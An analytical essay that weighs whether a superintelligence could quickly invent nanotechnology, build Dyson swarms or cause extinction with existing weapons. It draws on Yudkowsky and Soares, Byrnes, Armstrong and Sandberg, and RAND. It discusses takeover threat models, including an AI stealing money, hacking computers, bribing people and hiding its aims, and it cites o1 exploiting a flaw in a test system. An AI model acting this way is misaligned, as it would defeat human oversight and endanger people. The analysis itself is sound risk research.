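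The formula also treats *f* as fixed, which assumes that extra thinking can't take the place of experiments. Economists have a more flexible version, which *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies to research on AI. With *K* for experiments and *L* for thinking, it becomes:

output = (*f K*^ρ + (1 − *f*) *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = −1 the result matches the simple formula, so with *f* at 20% the ceiling is a fivefold speed-up. The ceiling rises to 25-fold at ρ = −0.5 and 3,125-fold at ρ = −0.2, and there is no ceiling when ρ is zero or above. Two people who agree about how much time experiments take today could therefore still disagree by a factor of hundreds about how much a superintelligence could speed up the work.

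### Fewer tests, and more at once

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would find many such replacements. It might find the answer in existing data or think of a quicker test. It might also run many crude tests together and untangle the results afterwards, which makes sense if analysis takes much less time than experiments. If methods like these cut the physical work tenfold, a 20-year project with *f* at 20% would speed up about 50 times instead of five, and take just under five months.

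Parallel laboratories could save a lot of time when the possible answers are known in advance. Suppose a reaction works at only one of a million settings of a dial, and each test shows whether the dial is too high or too low. Someone who tests one setting at a time needs up to 20 rounds, since each round halves the range. Someone who tests 1,000 settings at once needs two. If each round takes three weeks, testing in parallel cuts the time from up to 60 weeks to six, but it requires about 2,000 tests instead of 20. An AI working in secret would have to order those tests without anyone asking what they were for.

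Extra laboratories help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when one machine has to exist before another can be built. Drexler's factory depends on a long series of machines, each needed to build the next.

Some of the supplement's other suggestions need inventions of their own. One is a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that the AI need not wait for human technicians. Somebody would first have to develop it by ordinary slow methods. Another is to build a device that works whichever of the AI's ten best guesses is right. Its example is early GPS satellites, which engineers prepared to run with or without Einstein's correction to the clocks, but that covered only one uncertainty. A design with 50 interacting uncertainties, each with two possibilities, would have to allow for about 10¹⁵ combinations.

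The historical evidence is mixed. Biologists on the Human Genome Project found ways around the slow steps and mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment, but the whole project still took 13 of its planned 15 years. Einstein's theory of general relativity is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, so a careful physicist had good reason to believe the theory before the eclipse of 1919 confirmed it.

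But Einstein only needed to find the right equations. Physicists have had the equations for chemistry since the 1920s. The designer of a nanofactory needs to know what those equations imply for thousands of different arrangements of atoms, which is hard for a different reason.

### What it costs to simulate a molecule

Electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each depends on where all the others are. An exact calculation must include every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals, the states they can occupy. If half the electrons spin each way, ten electrons in ten orbitals have about 64,000 possible arrangements, twenty in twenty have 34 billion, and forty in forty have about 2 × 10²². Storing one number for each arrangement in the last case would take roughly 150 billion terabytes. Benzene, a simple ring of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, has 42 electrons.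 A large, reliable quantum computer might avoid much of this growth, but the AI would first need to have one.

Chemists therefore use approximations, and their usual standard of accuracy is a form of coupled cluster theory. The computation it requires grows as the seventh power of the size of the molecule. Doubling the size requires 128 times as much computation, so with 10,000 times as much computing power, chemists can only handle a molecule less than four times as large.

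Density functional theory (DFT) takes much less computation because it uses the overall electron density instead of following electrons individually. The computation required grows roughly as the cube of the system's size, so the same increase in computing power allows chemists to model a system more than 20 times as large. But DFT has to estimate how the electrons avoid one another. Its simpler versions also miss the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces, which matters a great deal in machines with parts this small. Chemists add corrections for that attraction, which they choose partly by comparison with better calculations and experiments.

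A small error in a calculated energy barrier causes a large error in the predicted reaction rate, because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts, which is common in DFT, changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold. When two reactions compete, that can be enough to predict the wrong outcome. CBN's carbon-placing experiments depended on such a competition, and the team could not have used a simplified calculation to predict which bond would nearly always break.

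These limits don't rule out designing nanomachines by computer. A designer can choose reactions whose energies differ so much that the errors don't matter. Gears and bearings are easier to model than reactions because no bonds form or break in them. Newer forms of coupled cluster theory also avoid most of the computation by treating interactions between distant electrons approximately. An AI might find even better shortcuts, and the steep growth in computation that today's methods require doesn't show that it can't. But it would need a way to check whether a shortcut worked for materials that nobody had made, and the obvious way is to make some and test them.

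### Learned shortcuts and robot laboratories

Protein folding once looked just as hopeless. A direct simulation advances about a femtosecond per step, so simulating a millisecond takes about a trillion steps. AlphaFold 2 avoided this simulation because it was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had already measured. Optimists can fairly cite it as a shortcut through an apparently intractable problem, though sceptics can fairly reply that the shortcut required decades of laboratory work by other people. For mechanosynthesis, CBN has published several hundred trials, which is far less data.

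Where measurements are scarce, researchers train models on calculations instead. In 2025 Meta released a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms. Models trained on such data come close to the DFT answer in a tiny fraction of the time, and one model trained on crystals also worked well for liquids and gases. However, a model trained on DFT also learns DFT's errors, and it is least trustworthy for arrangements of atoms unlike any in its training data, which are the ones an inventor of new kinds of machine would be working with.

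AI systems have also begun to run experiments. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, though other chemists disputed whether any of them was new. In a project that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks announced in early 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the best mixture cut the cost of the protein by about 40%. Running so many tests in parallel lowers *f*, but the reactions were well understood and the equipment already existed.

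Laboratories of that kind are still unusual. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) concludes that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with human workers on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks. Cost might not deter an AI that had stolen enough money, but the AI would still have to buy the robots from a supplier.

### Proofs and patients

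AI made much faster progress in mathematics in 2026 than in the laboratory. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Theoretical physics has similar cases. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a former physicist describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation that researchers understood in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. Claude completed it about a month later.

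For problems like these, *f* is close to zero because an AI can test ideas by computer, without waiting for physical experiments. The results are strong evidence for half of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, that AI can find ideas that generations of experts missed. They provide little evidence about the other half, that an AI could manage with very few experiments.

The evidence from physical science is less dramatic. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. As AI speeds up computation and analysis, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and to checking results. The formula predicts this shift, but the survey covers today's AI and measures what scientists believe about their own work. A backlog could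 also grow because good ideas had become easier to produce, even if laboratories were working as fast as ever.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found much more optimism among scientists who use ChatGPT. Among survey respondents, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these scientists had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, and over half of the average participant's scientific messages were about reading and writing, which are not the slow parts of a laboratory project.

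Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates how large the gains could become. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the results for statistics and computer science. Research output in those fields roughly doubles with present AI, and rises at most 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. In the simple formula, a ceiling of 16 corresponds to an *f* of about 6%. These fields involve hardly any laboratory work, so the ceiling for chemistry should be lower. Anthropic's economists present the figures as scenarios rather than forecasts. They start from the way people divide up research today, and a superintelligence might organise it quite differently.

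Drug development shows how long the physical stages can last. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but the drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Faster thinking can't change how quickly the disease progresses, and a trial has to last long enough to show whether patients' lungs get worse.

### Tasks that a computer can't mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly that AI's effects will arrive more slowly than its abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, where attempts can't be scored automatically,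 expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The research was about AI itself, so slow chemistry doesn't explain the failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably reply that many of these bottlenecks only slow down people who obey the rules. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, which they say take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. An AI making a weapon would not need a regulator's approval or have to keep its test subjects safe, so the length of drug trials is weak evidence about how long a weapon would take. It is better evidence about cures, including the personalised cancer treatments that Sable uses to gain control of the world's computers.

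The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks may also close. Kapoor and colleagues call their results early and plan to repeat the tests with better models. Inventing a replicator is also easy to check in one sense, because the machine either copies itself or doesn't, but each check takes hours or weeks, whereas a computer can check a step of a proof almost instantly. An AI that became excellent at open-ended research would still have to wait for those results, though it might need fewer of them.

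### Depending on people in the meantime

If the sceptics are right that the experiments would take years, an AI would seem to need human power stations, factories and laboratories for all that time, which would give people many chances to stop it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that a superintelligence would not know things it had no way of working out, and is willing to assume for the sake of argument that exotic nanotechnology doesn't exist. But Byrnes rejects the conclusion that the AI would be stuck in a long, gradual process. Byrnes argues that in days or weeks it could steal a great deal of money, break into most of the world's computers, and hire, bribe or threaten people to help it. It would use human infrastructure at first, but the people running that infrastructure might have little control over the AI.

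Byrnes's critics reply that an AI in control of the world's computers would still need people to keep the power on, as Sable does. Byrnes thinks a few robots with solar panels and scavenged chips could slowly rebuild without them, so this dispute is about robots and factories instead of chemistry. The critics' point still matters because if the AI has to wait a year or more before it can manage alone, there is a better chance that monitoring it, limiting its access to computers and investigating odd orders to laboratories will work.

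Another reply is that AIs may not need to invent things quickly. Companies may well build AIs that can do most human work before anyone builds a superintelligence that could invent nanotechnology in a few months. If those weaker AIs already run much of the economy, they could carry out slow experiments in laboratories that people had willingly handed to them.

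## Do any arguments need Dyson swarms or star lifting?

An AI might eventually become able to rebuild the solar system, even if it had to invent things slowly at first. Several well-known arguments involve projects on this scale, including Dyson swarms (very large numbers of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output) and star lifting (removing matter from a star to use as fuel or material). Writers use these projects to explain why an AI would want what humans have, or to show how much humanity could lose. They rarely suggest that an AI would use them to take over.

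The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends with the AI using stars for fuel, running computers the size of stars and boiling the oceans to cool its machines. This happens after the takeover, when people have lost or are losing. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the chapter's technologies speculative and say the chapter is partly meant to convey the stakes. They add that it "doesn't actually matter" how close the AI gets to the limits of physics. That is correct for their argument, because star-scale engineering is only a result of the takeover.

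A Dyson swarm could in principle be used as a weapon. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien civilisations, mentions speculation about using one to power directed-energy weapons. But the AI would first have to mine and launch an enormous amount of material in view of telescopes on Earth, and if nobody could stop it from doing that, it would have little need for the weapon.

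### How much the future could hold

Star-scale engineering matters more in estimates of how much humanity would lose by going extinct. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies. If each galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, together they contain about 10²¹ stars.

The expected loss from extinction is its probability multiplied by the value of the future that would be lost, and the number of reachable stars affects only that value. The value is large even without space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, 10¹⁷ people will live here, more than ten million times the present population. Someone who cares about future generations therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction even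 if no one ever builds a Dyson swarm.

Star-scale engineering matters to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but not to an argument that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If every reachable star could support as many lives as Earth, the total would be 10³⁸. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁸ would then save 10²⁰ lives in expectation, but only a tenth of a life if people stay on Earth. An argument for spending money on such a project therefore depends on star-scale engineering.

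### Would an AI spare Earth its sunlight?

The essay *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as the nearest large supply of mass and energy for making computers, which would give an AI a motive for star lifting. Some optimists argue instead that the solar system has so much mass and energy that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth and would leave it alone.

Yudkowsky replies to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a hole for Earth would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford to pay, though that doesn't give him a reason to.

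People could offer something in return for the sunlight, but Yudkowsky doubts that the AI would value it enough. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but not that a country gains more by trading with its neighbours than by taking their land. The AI would prefer trade only if people could turn the sunlight into something it valued more than whatever it could make with the same sunlight.

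The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all of the Sun's energy instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's evidence is that companies train AIs to be persistent because persistent AIs solve harder problems. For example, when OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise in 2024, the target computer failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the target itself and got the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is different from wanting unlimited energy. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with many untidy goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always advance. That is plausible, but nobody has built such an AI.

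Yudkowsky limits the conclusion to superintelligences that do not care about people, and a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum copy of the post, accepts it in that form. An AI that cared even slightly could keep everyone alive with very little energy. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The dispute is therefore about the AI's values, and the size of the Sun does not resolve it.

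The optimists' argument depends on star-scale engineering at least as much as Yudkowsky's does, because an AI can ignore Earth only if it can get what it wants elsewhere. If Dyson swarms are impossible, the AI has more reason to take Earth's land, metals and power stations. The optimists' objection then fails and Yudkowsky's answer to it is unnecessary, but the AI still has a motive to displace people.

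In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two further reasons that don't require a swarm. An AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. People who built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a dangerous rival to the first.

Only the claim that people would die because the sky went dark depends on a Dyson swarm. The swarm would have to be fairly complete, since blocking a tenth of the sunlight would cool the planet by about 7°C, and blocking half would cool it by about 46°C, to an average of −31°C. Spreading ice would add to the cooling in both cases. How long people would have before it got that cold depends on how quickly an AI could build the swarm.

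### From Dyson's shell to a swarm

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea behind Dyson swarms in 1960 in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a short paper about how to find aliens. Dyson pointed out that an industry growing by 1% a year would become a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years and would then need most of its star's light. Taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would require as much energy as the Sun gives out in 800 years, and the material could form a shell two or three metres thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. The shell would give off infrared radiation that telescopes could detect. Dyson said he was not predicting this for our solar system.

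Dyson soon explained that he meant a swarm of separate objects, not the rigid sphere many people had imagined, and that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible." According to *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025), a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would have to be about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene, one of the strongest known materials, and a thin shell would tend to buckle anyway. Collectors in separate orbits avoid both problems.

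### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out the best-known construction plan. They were interested in why we see no aliens, and wanted to show that a civilisation able to cross its own galaxy could easily reach others. The plan has a feedback loop:

1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The panels power mines, and launchers that throw material into space.
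3. Factories turn half of the material into solar collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun, which takes five years.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so mining speeds up.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight ends up as usable power on Mercury and that a tenth of this power goes into launching material. On these figures, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years.

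The Sun emits more than enough energy to dismantle Mercury, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the Sun, at 3.83 × 10²⁶ joules per second, emits that much in 78 minutes. At the plan's low efficiency, the work would require 39 hours of the Sun's whole output.

Solar collectors can power the launch of more collectors, so their total area could grow quickly. A square kilometre of collectors near Mercury receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into launching material. Each kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape Mercury, so one square kilometre can launch enough material for an equal area of collectors in under three days, and for about 670 square kilometres in five years. Starting from one square kilometre, six rounds of 670-fold growth would produce more than enough collectors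 to surround the Sun.

Nearly all of the 31 years therefore comes from the assumption that processing takes five years. By the same arithmetic, the project would take about six years if processing took six months, and more than two centuries if it took fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed the five years rather than deriving it from a factory design. They also assumed that people will eventually be able to automate any task they can perform, and treated AI and self-replicating machines as plausible within the next few millennia. So the 31 years begin only once someone has an industry on Mercury that can mine, build and make its own repairs without people.

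A later study, written by Smith (2021) as an undergraduate at Edinburgh, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, proposes a much smaller project and prefers Mars because it is cooler and easier to reach. Construction would start by 2040, and within fifty years more than 5.5 billion satellites would supply 18.35 terawatts, as much power as the world used in 2019. Each satellite would supply about 3.3 kilowatts, and the total would be about one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output. Smith puts Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as Earth, but the correct figure is 1.52; 1.88 is the length of Mars's year in Earth years. Mars therefore gets about 50% more sunlight than Smith assumed, which makes the plan easier than the paper suggests. Even if the plan succeeded completely, it would not noticeably dim Earth's sky.

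Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes confident predictions that Dyson swarms will arrive a few years after AI automates research, because almost nobody has worked out how hard they are to build. It proposes choosing a technology, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in weeks, which is a far less ambitious project than dismantling a planet.

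### Melting machines and colliding collectors

Heat is a serious problem for the 31-year plan. By the end, much of the Sun's output is going to Mercury, which is smaller than some moons. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all of that power turned into heat, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. No solid survives above about 4,000 K. The table shows how long the work would take for various limits on surface temperature, assuming each joule of lifting produces one joule of heat.

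| Surface temperature | What happens there | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Most rock is still solid | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant materials melt | 52 years |

At the efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, which wastes more energy, these times could be up to nine times as long.

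A builder could avoid much of the heat problem by using less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume collectors that average half a millimetre thick, but they say a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame is more likely. If a hundredth of Mercury were enough, lifting it at 2,000 K would take about 14 years. Asteroids are another option, since many small bodies shed heat more easily than one large one. Heat therefore rules out the original schedule, but it doesn't rule out building a swarm.

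The plan uses iron, which makes up about 70% of Mercury but, according to Smith, only 1% of its crust. Until the miners reached the core, the collectors would have to be made of something else.

Once in orbit, the collectors would need constant steering. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) estimates that without guidance, each collector in a full swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun would hit another within about two months. The fragments would hit more collectors, and the whole swarm could be dust within days. A swarm covering 1% of the sky would last longer, because each collector would have a collision only about once every 16 years.

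More encouragingly, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that some arrangements of large reflectors would hold their positions without active control, and that stacking the orbits in parallel could reduce collisions. An AI still running the swarm could also steer to avoid collisions, so Lacki's result is a bigger problem for abandoned swarms than for working ones. But steering is another job the machines would have to do without people, and a full swarm remains physics only.

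### Mining the Sun

For star lifting, too, energy is plentiful but the machinery doesn't exist. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface to a great distance takes *GM*/*R* joules, or about 1.9 × 10¹¹, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts 0.71% of its mass into energy, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), which is about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. Fusing the hydrogen would therefore release more than 3,000 times the energy needed to lift it.

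Real methods of lifting gas off the Sun would use more energy than the theoretical minimum. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, cite an estimate a hundred times higher for driving matter off the Sun's surface. Fusing the gas would still return more than 30 times the energy used to lift it, but this would take a reactor that burns ordinary hydrogen. Fusion experiments on Earth use rarer forms that fuse far more easily. Scoggins and Kipping set the engineering aside, and nobody has described a working machine for lifting the gas or burning it.

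Star lifting would also be slow. Even with the Sun's entire energy output, removing all of its matter would take about 30 million years at the minimum energy required, so no account of how an AI might defeat humanity can depend on it.

Star lifting itself also doesn't give an AI a reason to harm anyone. Scoggins and Kipping studied it as a way to keep a planet habitable, because a lighter star burns more slowly. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes a simulation in which star lifting keeps Earth at a suitable distance from the Sun for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

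### Could industry boil the oceans?

An AI could make Earth uninhabitable without blocking the Sun, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple balance. A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives, and the radiation grows as the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth's surface averages about 288 K (15°C). To bring it to 373 K, the boiling point of water, the total heat would have to rise by a factor of

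(373/288)⁴ ≈ 2.8

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so industry would have to add 1.8 times that. The table compares this with smaller increases and with the roughly 20 terawatts people use now.

| Average surface temperature | Total heat, compared with sunlight absorbed now | Extra power needed | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 1.15 times | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 870 |
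| 50°C | 1.6 times | 7.1 × 10¹⁶ W | 3,500 |
| 100°C | 2.8 times | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 11,000 |

At 1% growth a year, energy use would reach the level in the last row in a little over 900 years. If an AI's industry doubled every year, that would take less than 14 years.

In this model, the sunlight that already reaches Earth cannot heat the planet to 100°C. Earth reflects about 30% of that sunlight. If an AI captured this part too, by covering the whole planet with perfectly black solar panels, the absorbed energy would rise by a factor of only 1.4, and the average temperature would rise to about 42°C. Reaching 100°C would take nuclear power or energy beamed down from collectors in space.

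Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and the model leaves out this important feedback. Many climate scientists expect the oceans to start evaporating away if the Sun brightens by about a tenth, so the real threshold is probably much lower than 2.8, and a fully black Earth might eventually cross it. But the first row of the table would already be catastrophic for farming, and an AI that covered the world's fields with solar panels would starve people long before the oceans got hot.

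Greenblatt's guess about extinction after an AI takeover came mostly from industrial growth of this kind, so it doesn't need a Dyson swarm. Fusion on Earth would be enough, and the deuterium in seawater could supply the power for more than a million years. Fusion has only been partly demonstrated, but it is much closer than a swarm. A better reason for doubt is that an AI able to put its industry in space might have little reason to run it on a hot planet. Moving industry to space would spare Earth the heat, but Earth might still lose its sunlight.

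### Data centres in orbit

Satellites have used solar panels since 1958, and companies now want satellites to run AI. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that a Chinese project has launched 12 computing satellites and run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. In November 2026, Google ordered a rocket launch for Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI satellites (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

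The largest plan is SpaceX's Starmind. The US government authorised the constellation of up to 1 million data-centre satellites on 25 November (Digital Journal, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first one in orbit and until November 2040 to finish (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Nvidia has announced a computing platform for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

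Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet of orbital data centres at most. SpaceX's goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually. Its Starship rocket has reached orbit twice, and regulators have cleared it for about 145 launches a year. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures don't depend on that. Forethought is more optimistic, finding that cooling is manageable and that orbital data centres could compete on cost if launch prices fell from about $1,500 a kilogram to about $100. But it doesn't expect them to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030.

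Orbital data centres could give a hostile AI a refuge with its own power supply, but the AI would lose computing power unless someone on the ground kept launching replacements. Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, and Forethought estimates that such a data centre would lose about 9% of its computing power each year. At that rate, the AI would lose half of its capacity in a little over seven years.

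These satellites also don't show how soon anyone could build a Dyson swarm. If SpaceX met its goal of 100 gigawatts a year, it would need 3.8 million billion years to match the Sun's output. The 31-year plan is faster only because its factories build more factories, and nobody has yet built an industry that can copy itself this way on Earth, let alone on Mercury.

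## Could an AI cause extinction with weapons and chemicals that exist?

Nuclear missiles are ready to launch today, laboratories already handle deadly germs, and factories already make gases that warm the planet thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide does. If an AI could kill everyone with these, an argument that AI could cause extinction would not depend on nanotechnology or any other machine that nobody has built. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

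### RAND's hypothesis

The researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so the team tried to construct one from nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

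Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so to cause extinction an AI would have to kill more than 99.9999% of about 8.2 billion people. Killing 99% would be by far the worst disaster in history but would still leave 82 million people alive.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion about each route. The table lists these conclusions beside each route's requirements.

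| Route | What exists | What has to be assumed | RAND on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | More than 12,000 warheads | An AI that can launch them or trick people into doing so | No plausible way |
| Engineered disease | Natural pathogens, laboratories, AI that helps biologists | Far deadlier pathogens, and a way to reach isolated people | Cannot be ruled out |
| Deliberate warming | Factories that make potent greenhouse gases | Secret production on an enormous scale | A true threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

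The team also concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people, since it would have to go on killing after society had collapsed.

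These requirements are sensible for a deliberate extermination, but two of them don't apply to every route. An AI could cause extinction without aiming to if its industry made Earth uninhabitable and it did not care. The fourth requirement matters less for a slow process that continues by itself, such as warming from a gas that stays in the air for centuries. The four are also linked, since an AI that could deceive thousands of people would probably be good at breaking into control systems too. Multiplying four separate guesses would therefore understate the overall chance.

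Most published figures for extinction risk come from asking people for a number, which Vermeer's team thought of little use to policymakers. For example, *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health gave both nuclear famine and the malicious use of AI a "non-zero" risk of causing extinction this century. The Commission's figures for AI, 0.4% from people with a record of accurate forecasting and 3% from AI specialists, come from a 2022 tournament held before the release of ChatGPT. They show what informed people believed at the time, whereas RAND's approach at least produces physical claims that someone can check.

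### More than 12,000 warheads

The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of them, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). If an AI fired them all and each destroyed everything within 10 kilometres, without overlap, they would destroy about 3.9 million square kilometres, or 2.6% of the world's land. That radius is an overestimate for most modern warheads. Far more than 2.6% of people would die, because people are concentrated in cities, but a great many live outside them.

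Extinction would therefore have to come from the after-effects. Vermeer's team found that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland with fallout. They also considered nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and found that even an attack aimed at the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs.

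The comparison with the asteroid doesn't rule out extinction, because researchers disagree about whether people could survive such an impact, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. A disaster somewhat smaller than the one the asteroid caused might still cause extinction.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

Nuclear winter depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area, which may merge into a firestorm whose rising air carries soot upwards. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. The stratosphere is above the rain, so soot there can stay for years and block sunlight, causing crops to fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

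The chain is hard to quantify. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, identifies fires and smoke as one of the least certain parts. Nobody knows how well a modern city would burn after the blast had turned much of it to rubble, or how much of the rising soot the rain would wash out. The review found similarly large uncertainty at the end of the chain, where the number of deaths depends on how ecosystems, farmers, traders and governments respond to the cold.

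Estimates differ accordingly. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Xia and colleagues (2022), who calculated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expected fires to produce less soot, spread it less widely and have milder effects.

Scientists disagree about nuclear winter largely according to where they work. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the disagreement to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of nuclear winter and Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, answered that the effects were too uncertain to predict. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies still tend to predict severe cooling, and some have calculated that a US–Russian war could make the world as cold as the last ice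 age or colder. Scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads tend to doubt that the cooling would be severe.

Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack cannot credibly threaten to launch one. That is a good reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions closely, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a burning city makes. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

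The National Academies propose that future studies model wars of up to 2,000 warheads, and they consider a country at war more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it. An AI trying to kill everyone would have no reason to follow military doctrine, so RAND's assumption that every warhead is fired suits this question better. But it also means assuming that the AI could take over nine countries' arsenals at once.

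The dispute affects the likely death toll much more than the chance that anyone would survive. Even if more than 5 billion people starved, roughly 3 billion would still be alive. Smoke would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light, but this seems to add relatively few deaths. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which uses simulations covering up to 15 years, puts the extra deaths after an India–Pakistan war in the thousands.

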